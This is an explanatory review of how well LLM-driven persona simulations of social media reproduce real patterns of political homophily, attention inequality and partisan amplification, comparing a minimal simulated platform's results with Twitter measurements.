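# How well simulated social networks of AI personas reproduce the patterns of real social media

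## What these simulations are and how a match is measured

Generative social simulation is a research method that fills an artificial social media platform with simulated users and lets a large language model choose what each of them posts, shares and follows. Researchers took it up in 2023, largely because they lacked alternatives. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) explain in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that nobody can rerun a real platform under different rules to see how its users would have behaved, and that the big platforms have cut back the data they give to outsiders.

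The simulated users form a network of who follows whom and whose posts spread. Judging whether this network resembles a real one is hard because resemblance can mean different things. It can mean that the two networks show the same general trends, that their measurements are nearly identical, or that the same process formed them.

### Language models, agents and personas

A large language model is a program that continues text. Barolo (2026) describes how it works in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers. Given some text, called the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore yield different answers. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and then on sample instructions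 with good answers and on people's rankings of rival answers. This later training makes models follow instructions, but it also makes them more agreeable than many of the people they imitate. Barolo names this training as the main reason simulated discussions often drift towards consensus.

Generative social simulations build on agent-based models, a much older method in which many simulated individuals, called agents, follow rules and interact, and group patterns arise from their actions. Classical agents are described by numbers, such as an opinion between −1 and 1 and a setting for how strongly the agent prefers its own side. They cannot read a headline or argue about one. In a generative social simulation, the agents use a language model to decide and write, so sentences replace the numbers. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) explain the drawback in *From Caricature to Collective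 Artifact*. A modeller who sets a number knows how much it counts, but nobody sets how much each sentence in a prompt counts.

A persona is the set of sentences that tell the model whom to play. Many researchers build personas from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large US survey of voters. One persona in Michailidis and colleagues is a married, high-income woman of 32 from California with a graduate degree, a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden and likes wine tasting. The survey also asks people to rate parties and public figures from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love" that party or person, and a rating of 10 or less becomes "You hate". These lines represent affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other.

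Each agent's persona appears in every prompt for that agent and is never shown to other agents. Other agents see a public biography of at most 140 characters, which the language model writes from the persona.

### One turn on a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg's platform has 500 agents and runs for 10,000 steps. At each step, the program picks one agent at random and gives it a feed of ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five widely reposted ones from accounts it doesn't. The program also draws ten headlines from a set of 210,000 news items. It puts the posts, the headlines and the agent's persona into a prompt, and the language model chooses whether to repost one of the posts, share a headline with a comment, or do nothing.

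After an agent reposts something, the program shows it the public biography and follower count of the post's author and asks whether to follow that person. If the agent says yes, the program adds a tie to the network. The program then draws the next agent. Each action changes later feeds, since a new tie alters what the agent will see and a repost makes strangers more likely to see the post. No agent sees the whole network, and any large pattern has to build up from thousands of these choices.

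### Where the method came from

These simulations grew out of two projects from 2023. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built "generative agents", language-model characters with memory and plans who lived together in a small sandbox world and behaved believably enough to inspire many imitations. Later that year, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to news feeds in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to simulate 500 personas drawn from ANES respondents who used Twitter, gave the personas news stories from 1 July 2020, and had them post, like and comment for roughly one simulated day.

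One study ran the same agents under three feeds. The first showed popular posts only from accounts the agent followed, the second showed popular posts from everybody, and the third, a "bridging" feed, favoured posts that members of the opposite party had liked. The bridging feed produced the most conversation across party lines and the least toxic language.

The follower network in that study was an input. The program assigned each agent 30 others to follow and was more likely to pick those closer to it politically. The study could therefore show how talk flows through a segregated network, but not whether language-model agents segregate by themselves. Larooij and Törnberg's platform lets agents choose whom to follow, so its network is a result that researchers can compare with real networks. Many other simulations have since reported such results. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026)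 lists simulations that report homophily, echo chambers and the friendship paradox (most people have fewer friends than their friends do), and notes that toxic behaviour and varied content remain hard to reproduce.

### Three patterns, and two kinds of amplification

These studies usually try to reproduce stylised facts, which are broad regularities found in many data sets and stated without exact numbers. One example from criminology is that a few addresses account for a large part of a city's crime. Three stylised facts matter for social media.

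*Political homophily* is the tendency to form ties with people of one's own party more often than expected by chance. *Attention inequality* is the concentration of followers or reposts on a few accounts or posts. *Partisan amplification* is the tendency of stronger partisans to receive more followers and reposts than moderates. Larooij and Törnberg tried to reproduce these three patterns with a minimal model, one kept as simple as possible to isolate a mechanism. They say they did not try to match exact distributions.

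Partisan amplification is easy to confuse with algorithmic amplification, the extra visibility that a ranking system gives some content compared with an unranked feed. Either can occur alone. In a purely chronological feed, partisans still gain attention if readers prefer to repost them, while a ranking system that promotes cooking videos amplifies content without giving partisans more attention. To separate the two, a researcher has to turn the ranking off and measure again. Larooij and Törnberg's standard feed has a simple ranking, since half of it favours posts with many reposts. When they turned this ranking off, the link between partisanship and attention grew stronger.

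### Measuring homophily

The usual measure is the E–I index, which subtracts ties within groups (internal, *I*) from ties between groups (external, *E*) and divides by all ties:

$$EI = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The index runs from −1, where every tie stays inside a party, to +1, where every tie crosses party lines. If 8 ties in 100 cross, the index is (8 − 92)/100 = −0.84. Adding one to the index and halving the result gives the cross-party share, here 8%. In the 2023 feed study, the index for comments was −0.89 with followed accounts only and +0.33 under the bridging feed, so the share of comments that crossed party lines rose from about 5.5% to 66.5%.

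Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, trace the index to a 1988 paper by David Krackhardt and Robert Stern. They say its chief weakness is that the formula has no term for group size, so a value of 0 does not necessarily mean random mixing. Suppose one party makes up a fraction *f* of the users, partners meet at random and everyone has the same number of ties. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) gives the expected share of within-group ties as *f*² + (1 − *f*)². With two equal parties, that share is 0.50 and the E–I index is 0. With an 80/20 split, the share is 0.68 and the index is −0.36, even though no one prefers their own party.

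The cross-group ratio repairs this. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, divide the observed share of cross-group ties by the share expected by chance:

$$H = \frac{C_{obs}}{C_{exp}}, \qquad C_{exp} \approx 2f(1-f) \text{ for two groups}$$

A ratio of 1 means random mixing and anything below 1 means homophily. The same E–I index can go with quite different ratios:

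| Party sizes | Cross-party ties per 100 | E–I index | Expected by chance | Cross-group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 8 | −0.84 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 80/20 | 8 | −0.84 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 50/50 | 32 | −0.36 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 80/20 | 32 | −0.36 | 32 | 1.00 |

Even the ratio is based on the assumption that members of both parties have about the same number of ties. If the larger party in the 80/20 case also holds 90% of all tie ends, chance gives only 18 cross-party ties in 100, so 8 observed ones give a ratio of 0.44 instead of the 0.25 in the table. Such imbalances are likely on platforms where a few accounts have most of the followers.

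Another difficulty is that the index leaves out independents. Michailidis and colleagues compute it from ties among Democrats and Republicans. If a network has 100 such ties and 300 that involve an independent, an index of −0.84 describes only a quarter of its ties.

### Measuring attention inequality

The Gini coefficient condenses inequality into one number, from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one holder has everything. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, define it as the average difference between two randomly drawn holders, divided by twice the mean. For hand calculation Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, a study of how crime clusters at addresses, give a handier form:

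$$G = \frac{1}{n}\left(2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,y_i - n - 1\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of accounts, *i* is an account's rank counting up from the smallest, and *y* is its share of the total. For example, if five accounts have 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 followers, their shares are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of rank times share is 4.7, so the Gini coefficient is (9.4 − 6)/5 = 0.68.

Sparse counts raise the Gini coefficient. Bernasco and Steenbeek give the example of ten crimes in ten places, one each, which has a Gini of 0. Deleting every other crime leaves five places with one crime and five with none, and the coefficient rises to 0.50, although the process that places the crimes has not changed. They propose comparing the data with the most even spread that the counts allow, which gives 0 in both cases.

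Reposts are just as sparse as crimes. Suppose they landed on posts purely at random, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The Gini coefficient would then be

$$G = e^{-2\lambda}\left[I_0(2\lambda) + I_1(2\lambda)\right]$$

where *I*₀ and *I*₁ are modified Bessel functions, standard in any statistics package. The platform of Larooij and Törnberg averages 6.9 followers per agent and 1.1 reposts per post, and the formula of Vila and Saulo gives about 0.21 and 0.50 for those means. The simulated values, 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, lie far above both, so the inequality is real. That reposts look more concentrated than followers is much weaker evidence of anything, because blind chance alone would put them 0.29 apart and the simulation puts them 0.11 apart.

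### Measuring partisan amplification

To measure this pattern, Michailidis and colleagues score each respondent's partisan strength. They subtract the respondent's 0–100 rating of the Democratic Party from their rating of the Republican Party, divide by 100 to get a score *P* between −1 and 1, and drop the sign. Someone who rates Republicans 85 and Democrats 15 has a strength of 0.70. Someone who rates both parties the same scores 0, whether they like or loathe them.

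They then correlate strength with the reposts an agent receives. Larooij and Törnberg do the same with followers as well, using the Pearson coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

with *x* for partisan strength and *y* for followers or reposts. Take five agents with strengths 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and with 4, 6, 2, 8 and 10 followers. The top of the fraction is 3.5, the bottom is 5, and *r* is 0.70. Now let the agent with strength 0 become a celebrity with 24 followers. Nothing else changes, and *r* drops to −0.49.

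One account can do this because attention is so unequal. The more a few accounts dominate, the more the correlation depends on which accounts they are, so a small correlation from a few runs is suspect. The size of the correlation also matters. The minimal platform's *r* of 0.11 for followers means that partisan strength accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

### Five grades of match

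A simulated network can match a real one in five respects, and each calls for its own evidence.

*Right direction* means that the simulated pattern differs from chance in the same direction as the real one. For example, cross-party ties are rarer than chance would produce, or a correlation is above zero. The Gini coefficient has to be compared with its chance value instead of zero, because random counts also give a value above zero. Many different processes can produce the right direction.

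*Right size* means that the simulated number agrees with a measured one. Checking this requires measurements of the same quantity in comparable people, which are scarce. Michailidis and colleagues use a Twitter network of US legislators in which 21.5% of ties cross party lines, equivalent to an E–I index of −0.57, and warn that legislators are not ordinary users. Researchers can also force agreement by calibration, adjusting a model's settings until its output matches the data. Such agreement is weak evidence until the model also fits data not used for calibration.

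*Right shape of distribution* means that the whole curve matches, since very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0.50 when half the accounts have nothing and the rest have equal amounts, but it is also 0.50 for an exponential distribution, which slopes smoothly from many small accounts to a few large ones. Chang and colleagues therefore compare the full spread of friend counts in their generated networks with the spread in eight real friendship networks.

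*Right cause* means that the simulated pattern arises for the same reason as the real one. The standard tool is ablation, which removes one component and measures what changes. When Michailidis and colleagues deleted a few partisan sentences from the personas without changing the platform, the network went from near-total segregation to a level of cross-party ties close to Twitter's. Ablation can show what causes a pattern in the simulation, but showing that the same cause operates in real people requires evidence about them.

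*Right response to a change* means that when researchers alter the feed, the simulated network changes as a real one would. Testing this requires a comparison with an experiment on human users. Matching the static measures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass.

How many of these a simulation needs depends on the claim made from it. Validation tests whether a model represents the real process well enough to support that claim. A claim that reposting and following are enough to split a network by party requires the right direction and the right cause. A claim that a new feed would cut segregation by a tenth also requires the right size and the right response.

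Each of these matches must also be robust, meaning that it holds under reasonable changes to the prompt, model or design. This is hard to achieve with language models. Michailidis and colleagues cite an audit in which rewriting personas from prose into a bullet list shifted cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

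## What is measured on human social media

We can tell whether a simulated pattern is the right size only if someone has measured that pattern in people. Researchers have counted follows between Democrats and Republicans several times, nearly always on Twitter and among people who care a lot about politics. They have also measured how unevenly Twitter users distribute their attention. There is much less evidence on whether strong partisans get more of that attention, and most of it comes from studies that measured something slightly different.

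### Follows across party lines

Chang and colleagues and Michailidis and colleagues both compare their networks with data from Halberstam and Knight (2016), *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks*. On 5 November 2012, the day before the US election, Halberstam and Knight downloaded a list of the 2.2 million Twitter users who followed at least one candidate for the House of Representatives. They labelled users liberal if they followed more Democratic than Republican candidates, and conservative if they followed more Republicans. They then collected about 90 million follow links among these users, leaving out the followers of any account with 10,000 or more followers to keep media and campaign accounts out of the network.

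Liberals made up 36% of the users. Inside the network, conservatives made up 33% of the accounts that liberals followed, and liberals made up 20% of the accounts that conservatives followed. Michailidis and colleagues misreport these figures as shares of users, writing that 33% of liberals follow conservatives. That would mean that two in three liberals followed no conservatives, but in the data the average liberal followed about 40 liberals and 18 conservatives. Michailidis and colleagues also mistakenly describe the 2.2 million users as tweets.

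Chang and colleagues turn the same data into a cross-group ratio of 0.528. Their figure follows if one weights the 33% and the 20% by the number of accounts each group followed (58.6 on average for liberals, 68.5 for conservatives). That gives a cross-party share of 24.4%, where random mixing between groups of 36% and 64% would give 46.1%. But the average counts in Halberstam and Knight's table imply slightly lower cross-party shares, 31% for liberals and 16% for conservatives. Probably the percentages average over users while the counts pool all ties, so that people who follow many accounts weigh more. Pooling gives a cross-party share of 20.6%, so the ratio could be either of these:

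$$H = \frac{0.244}{0.461} = 0.53 \qquad\text{or}\qquad H = \frac{0.206}{0.461} = 0.45$$

The two versions have E–I indices of −0.51 and −0.59. A simulation with an index in this range matches the 2012 data about as well as the data allow.

Halberstam and Knight also report an isolation index of 0.403. This index is the conservative share of the average conservative's contacts minus the conservative share of the average liberal's contacts. It is 0 when both groups have the same mix of contacts and 1 when each group has contacts only on its own side. Their value is close to the 0.394 that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found among Americans who discuss politics with each other offline, and well above the values that Chang and colleagues list from the same work for families (0.243) and workplaces (0.168).

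Conservatives look more loyal to their own side in these data, at 80% against 67% for liberals, but they were also the larger group. A conservative who picked accounts at random would have ended up with 64% conservatives and a liberal with only 36% liberals, so liberals departed further from chance. Halberstam and Knight have a simple model for this. Let *w* be a group's share of the users, *p*ₛ the probability that two members of the same group connect, and *p*_d the probability that members of different groups do. The share of the group's ties that stay inside it is then

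$$S = \frac{p_s\,w}{p_s\,w + p_d\,(1-w)}$$

A bigger group has a higher share of ties within the group even when everybody has the same preferences. When Halberstam and Knight split the network by state, the larger group was more homophilous in every state.

### Do people prefer their own party?

Follow data alone cannot show whether people choose accounts because of party, because members of a party also tend to share hobbies, towns and friends, and a platform may recommend them to one another. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues isolated the effect of party in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021). They built eight human-looking bot accounts that were identical except for which party they supported and how strongly. The bots followed 842 randomly assigned users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, and the researchers counted who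 followed back. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot from their own party as one from the other party, and this preference was equally strong among Democrats and Republicans. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter stopped the bots after two days.

A threefold preference for one's own party would roughly reproduce the 2012 network. With *p*ₛ = 3*p*_d and two equal parties, the formula above gives 75% of ties within parties, or a cross-group ratio of 0.50. The agreement may be partly luck, since following back a stranger is only one way to form a tie. Still, it suggests that a moderate preference is enough to explain the network, without a near-total refusal to follow the other side.

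People also block political opponents. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments of the same kind, in which users again favoured their own party when following back. In the first, users were also about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the opposing party as one from their own. In the second, they were about four times as likely to block an opposing bot as a politically neutral one. Democrats blocked opposing bots more than Republicans did. In a follow-up survey, a main reason people gave for blocking was that they didn't want to see the account's posts. Agents on Larooij and Törnberg's platform cannot block, so any segregation there has to come from choosing whom to follow.

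### Legislators, and a trend over time

Michailidis and colleagues' other benchmark, 21.5% cross-party ties, comes from *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter* by Gopal, Kim and colleagues (2024). They collected the accounts of 4,108 state legislators between June and August 2020 and found 159,346 follows among them. With 2,244 Democrats and 1,853 Republicans, random ties across the whole country would cross party lines about half the time, so 21.5% corresponds to a cross-group ratio of about 0.43.

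That ratio is probably too low. Only 6.4% of the follows crossed state lines, and many state legislatures lean heavily towards one party, so their members have fewer opponents to follow in their own state than the national totals suggest. Legislators also have to work with the opposition in their own chamber, which gives them a professional reason to follow opponents. Gopal and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that sharing a party multiplied the odds of a follow by about 4 within a state and by about 10 between states.

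Garimella and Weber (2017), in *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, measured something else again: how one-sided people are in following and retweeting a fixed list of politicians and media outlets. For each user they start with one imaginary follow on each side and then add the real ones, giving α on the left and β on the right. The score is

$$p = 2\left|\,0.5 - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,\right|$$

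Someone who follows three left-wing accounts and one right-wing account (α = 4, β = 2) scores 0.33, the same as someone who follows one Democrat and nobody else on the list (α = 2, β = 1). Someone who follows ten Democrats and no Republicans scores 0.83. The average therefore depends heavily on how many listed accounts people follow.

Chang and colleagues read the follow scores as 0.33 to 0.42 and compare them with simulated scores above 0.5. They describe the formula with plain counts of left and right accounts, which would give a score of 1 to a person who follows only one Democrat and no Republicans. If they computed the simulated scores that way, part of the gap between model and humans comes from how the scores were calculated. The two measures also cover different ties, since Garimella and Weber looked at follows of famous accounts and Chang and colleagues looked at friendships between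 ordinary personas.

The trend in one-sidedness is more useful than its level. Garimella and Weber found that one-sidedness rose by 10–20% in relative terms between 2009 and 2016, whether measured by follows, retweets or hashtags. But Garimella and Gionis (2017), in *The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media*, followed the retweet networks around particular controversial topics from 2011 to 2016 and found no consistent long-term trend. They found instead that polarisation tended to rise when a topic drew more activity. A benchmark from the eve of a presidential election may therefore be unusually high, though more so for retweets than for follows, which accumulate over years.

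### How far echo chambers exist

Larooij and Törnberg name echo chambers as one of the main problems of social media, but acknowledge that researchers dispute how common they are. Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things, and Halberstam and Knight's data could support either side. Measured by follows, a fifth to a third of the accounts in a user's political network came from the other camp, so hardly anyone was cut off from it. But the political messages that reached users through the network came mostly from their own side. Of the candidates' tweets that reached liberals through other users' retweets, 90% came from Democrats, and 90% of those that reached conservatives came from Republicans. Under random exposure, these shares would have been 48% and 52%.

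Retweets look more segregated than follows in other data too. Among the legislators studied by Gopal and colleagues, 9.5% of retweets crossed party lines, against 21.5% of follows and 23.0% of mentions. *Retweets amplify the echo chamber effect* finds echo chambers in both the retweet and follow networks of the same Twitter users, but more pronounced ones in the retweets. Twitter made follow data hard to collect, so researchers often use retweets instead, and much of the literature describes the more segregated network. The simulated follow network on the minimal platform has an E–I index of −0.84, which is close to that of the legislators' retweets (−0.81) and far from that of their follows (−0.57).

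The choice of users matters as much as the choice of ties. Someone who follows a candidate for the House is more interested in politics than most users, and probably more attached to a side. Halberstam and Knight found an isolation index of 0.228 among users in their sample who followed politicians from both parties, against 0.403 for the whole sample. They conclude that their result may be an upper bound for Twitter as a whole.

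Their way of labelling people can also overstate homophily. About 90% of the users followed candidates of only one party, and those follows decided who counted as liberal or conservative. If friends copy each other's follows, they will get the same label, and the network will look more homophilous than their actual opinions would make it. The median user had only 9 links inside the network out of 48 in total. Most of the accounts these people followed had no party label and were left out of the calculation.

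The size of the resulting overstatement is unknown, but it could be large. For illustration, if a fifth of an evenly split population sends 25% of its ties across party lines, everyone else ignores party, and all users have equally many ties, then 45% of ties cross party lines and the cross-group ratio is 0.90. Sampling only the active fifth would give a ratio of 0.50. Since the ANES samples ordinary voters, a faithful simulation built from it should be less segregated than the human benchmarks, and matching them exactly would be a sign of too much homophily.

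However, a network from 2012 understates present one-sidedness if one-sidedness kept rising after 2016. All the homophily data also predate Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, now X, so they may describe the users of today's platforms poorly.

### Who gets the attention

The evidence on attention inequality is much better, because measuring it doesn't require guessing anyone's politics. Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, tracked about 5,600 randomly chosen Twitter accounts from March to October 2014. The Gini coefficient was 0.94 for followers, 0.91 for mentions and 0.90 for retweets received. The top 1% of accounts had about 60% of all followers and half of all retweets.

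Effort was much less unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59 for tweets posted and 0.68 for accounts followed. Zhu and Lerman attribute the difference to feedback: users whom others retweet and mention gain followers, who then retweet and mention them more, while users who get little attention tend to lose followers. Follower inequality kept growing during the months they studied. Their sample also misses accounts that never tweeted, which presumably have few followers, so follower inequality across all accounts may be even higher.

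The 0.90 for retweets is hard to compare directly with the minimal platform's 0.94 for reposts, because the first totals the retweets each user received and the second counts each post separately. Zhu and Lerman found that attention was distributed somewhat more evenly across posts than across users. On the minimal platform it was less even across posts, perhaps only because the repost counts are so sparse.

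Myers, Sharma and colleagues at Twitter analysed every follow among 175 million active users in the second half of 2012, about 20 billion in all (*Information Network or Social Network?*, 2014). The median user had 16 followers, 95% of users had 339 or fewer, and the most popular account had 14.7 million. Dividing follows by users gives a mean of about 114, seven times the median.

Myers and colleagues also fitted curves to these counts, which allows a rough estimate of the Gini coefficient. For a log-normal distribution it depends only on the spread σ of the logarithms:

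$$G = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{2}\right)$$

The fitted log-normal curve, with σ² = 3.36, gives a follower Gini of about 0.8. The true value must be higher, because the curve implies a mean of only 91 followers and so misses many of the largest accounts' followers. A power law, which has a heavier tail, fitted the follower counts better. For a simulation of Twitter, a follower Gini anywhere between the low 0.80s and 0.94 is defensible, depending on the year and on which accounts count as users.

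Newer measurements confirm the pattern but don't provide a better estimate. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) reports that activity and engagement are highly concentrated on every platform it covers, most of all on X and Gab, and that this concentration is mostly stable over time. However, it computes the Gini coefficient on logarithms, which shrinks the differences, so its values are not comparable with the 0.94 from 2014. For example, four accounts with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 followers have an ordinary Gini of 0.69, but the Gini of their logarithms (0, 1, 2 and 3) is 0.42. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) shows the pattern forming on a young platform, where follower inequality grew strongly as new users arrived after the 2024 US election.

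*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) finds that comments on Reddit are more concentrated among a few users in larger communities, even after correcting for the mathematical effect of size on the Gini coefficient. Comments measure activity rather than attention, but if attention behaves similarly, a network of 500 agents should be somewhat more equal than a platform of millions. A small simulation that matches the figure of 0.94 exactly would then be too unequal.

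### Do strong partisans get more of it?

The idea behind partisan amplification comes from the sociologist Chris Bail, who argues that platforms act as a "social media prism" that makes politics look more extreme and hostile than it is. The most closely related studies of human users do not measure the correlation that Larooij and Törnberg use.

Some studies look at the content of posts. In 2021 Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds that people shared a post by 67%. This is strong evidence that posts about opponents spread, and many of those posts are hostile. But a moderate politician who attacks the other party benefits just as a hardliner does, and the posts all come from elites, so the result doesn't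 give a correlation between how extreme ordinary users are and how much their posts are shared.

In 2022, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues published Twitter's audit of algorithmic amplification by its own ranking system. They compared users of the personalised feed with nearly two million daily users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it favoured far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones. The audit therefore does not support the common belief that the algorithm promotes extremes, and it does not show whether readers promote them without its help.

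Mosleh and colleagues tested whether the strength of a bot's partisanship affected how many users followed it back. Half of the bots were strong partisans, with a candidate's name in their profile name and a campaign image as the background, and the others supported their party more mildly. Strength made no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, strongly partisan users seemed to prefer strongly partisan bots from their own side, but the evidence was borderline.

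Martel and colleagues added a neutral account in their second experiment, which allows a rough test of whether partisanship helps an account gain followers. Compared with the neutral account, a bot that shared the user's party had a follow-back rate 5.5 percentage points higher, and a bot from the opposing party had one 7.2 points lower. A partisan account seen equally by both parties would therefore gain about as many followers as a neutral one, or slightly fewer. If its posts circulate mostly among its own side, it would gain more. Partisan amplification could then be a by-product of homophily, even if nobody prefers extreme accounts as such.

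People's expectations about their audience may add to this. Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, found that partisans share news that favors their side partly because they expect like-minded followers to approve, and hold back news that might upset followers who disagree. That would explain why partisans keep posting partisan content, but it doesn't show that such posts reach more people than moderate ones.

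Posting activity is a confounder in any measurement of human users. Zhu and Lerman found that users who post more have more followers and get more retweets. If strong partisans also post more, they would gain attention on a real platform even if readers did not prefer partisan content. The minimal platform largely removes this effect by picking agents at random to act, so even if the simulated correlation matched the human one perfectly, the two could have different causes.

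The table lists what a simulation could aim for.

| Target | Human value | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party follows, politically active users, 2012 | 21–24% of ties, cross-group ratio 0.45–0.53, isolation index 0.403 | Halberstam and Knight | Direction firm; size probably overstates homophily among ordinary users |
| Cross-party ties, state legislators, 2020 | 21.5% of follows, 9.5% of retweets | Gopal and colleagues | Precise for legislators, a poor guide to anyone else |
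| Preference for strangers of one's own party | Follow-back nearly three times as likely | Mosleh and colleagues | Replicated, but only among politically active users |
| One-sided following of politicians and media, 2009–2016 | 0.33–0.42 | Garimella and Weber | Weak as a target; depends on how many accounts people follow |
| Follower inequality | Gini 0.94 in 2014, above 0.8 in 2012 | Zhu and Lerman; Myers and colleagues | Firm that it is very high; exact value depends on who counts as a user |
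| Retweet inequality between users | Gini 0.90 in 2014 | Zhu and Lerman | One sample, and not comparable with counts per post |
| Extra followers or reposts for stronger partisans | No comparable number | Mosleh and colleagues; Martel and colleagues | Open, including the direction |

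## A minimal simulated platform and its results

Twitter data provide targets for two of the three patterns: few follows cross party lines, and a few accounts hold most of the followers. The third pattern, extra attention for strong partisans, has no human figure to match. Larooij and Törnberg tried to produce all three on a platwith very few features. Agents can post, repost and follow, but they cannot like, comment, block or unfollow. This approach is called minimal modelling, and they cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod for it. If a pattern appears in a model with very few parts, those parts are enough to produce it, though other factors may also contribute in reality.

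### One step in order

Each of the 500 agents has a persona drawn from the 2020 ANES, to which a language model adds an occupation and more detailed hobbies. These additions are guesses, so part of every persona reflects the model's training data rather than the survey respondent. The agents in the main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024.

At each step, an agent sees ten headlines and ten posts, then comments on a headline or reposts something. After a repost, it decides whether to follow the author. Five of the posts come from accounts the agent follows, and can include other people's posts that those accounts reposted. The other five are posts by strangers, and those with many reposts are more likely to appear.

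An agent sees the author's biography only after choosing which post to repost, so the biography cannot influence that choice. Agents gain followers only through reposts, so an agent whose posts nobody reposts ends the run with none.

A run has 10,000 steps, which gives each agent about 20 turns. In the average run, agents reposted in 52.5% of the steps (about 5,250 reposts) and wrote a post in 47.4% (about 4,740 posts). They almost never chose to do nothing, although real users spend much of their time just reading.

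Drawing agents at random also makes them almost equally active. The number of turns per agent has a Gini coefficient of about 0.13, whereas Zhu and Lerman measured 0.59 for the tweets that human users posted. Unequal activity therefore can't explain any large inequality in attention on this platform.

The headlines come from a public dataset of HuffPost stories published between 2012 and 2022. HuffPost leans left, so Republican agents must choose what to share from headlines written mostly for liberals. This may make them more likely than Democratic agents to post hostile comments.

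### The five runs

Which agent acts, which posts it sees and which words the model generates all depend on chance, so no two runs are the same. Larooij and Törnberg ran the base version five times. The table gives their results, with the E–I index also converted into the share of ties that cross party lines.

| Run | E–I index | Cross-party ties | Partisan strength and followers (*r*) | Partisan strength and reposts (*r*) | Gini, followers | Gini, reposts |
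|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.74 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.86 | 7% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −0.85 | 7.5% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 4 | −0.89 | 5.5% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 5 | −0.84 | 8% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | −0.84 | 8% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The Gini coefficients barely vary between runs, and the E–I index varies a little. The correlations with partisan strength range from near zero to 0.14.

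### Segregation by party

Random mixing could produce an average index of −0.84, meaning 8% of ties cross party lines, only if 96% of the partisan agents belonged to the same party. The expected cross-party share under random mixing is 2*f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the larger party's share of those agents. This equals 0.08 when *f* is 0.96, but the ANES sample is much more evenly split.

Concentrated attention hardly distorts this comparison on this platform, though it can in principle, as the 80/20 example with unequal ties showed. Agents act equally often whatever their party, so each party sends out ties roughly in proportion to its size. With two equal parties, half of all ties would cross party lines by chance even if every popular account were a Democrat, because all Republican ties would cross and no Democratic ties would. With a 55/45 split, the chance share lies between 45% and 55%,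 depending on which party the popular accounts belong to.

Larooij and Törnberg also ran label propagation on the network. This algorithm gives every agent its own label, then repeatedly replaces each label with the one most common among the agent's neighbours until stable groups remain. It uses only the ties, yet the groups it found in the network they show match the parties closely. This indicates that party is the main dividing line in the network, ahead of religion, region or hobbies. It is hardly independent evidence of a partisan split, though, since a network with 92% of its partisan ties inside parties will nearly always divide this way.

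The direction of the result is therefore secure, but its size is more doubtful because even the least segregated run has a smaller share of cross-party ties (13%) than the 21–24% in Halberstam and Knight's data on politically active Twitter users.

### Attention compared with chance

The baselines for the Gini values of 0.83 and 0.94 come from the formula given earlier for counts that land purely at random (the Poisson distribution). The average post has 1.1 reposts, so

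$$G_{\text{reposts}} = e^{-2.2}\,(2.629+1.914) = 0.111\times 4.543 \approx 0.50$$

The average agent has 6.9 followers, so

$$G_{\text{followers}} = e^{-13.8}\left[I_0(13.8)+I_1(13.8)\right] = 0.108+0.104 \approx 0.21$$

The same distribution gives chance values for the other figures Larooij and Törnberg report. For example, 10% of posts would have three or more reposts by chance alone, and those posts would account for 30% of all reposts.

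| | Chance alone | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, followers | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Followers held by the top 10% of agents | 17% | 75–80% |
| Followers of the most popular agent | about 16 | 203 |
| Gini, reposts | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Reposts held by the top 10% of posts | 30% | 90% |
| Posts with no reposts | 33% | at least 79% |
| Reposts of the most popular post | about 7 | 243 |

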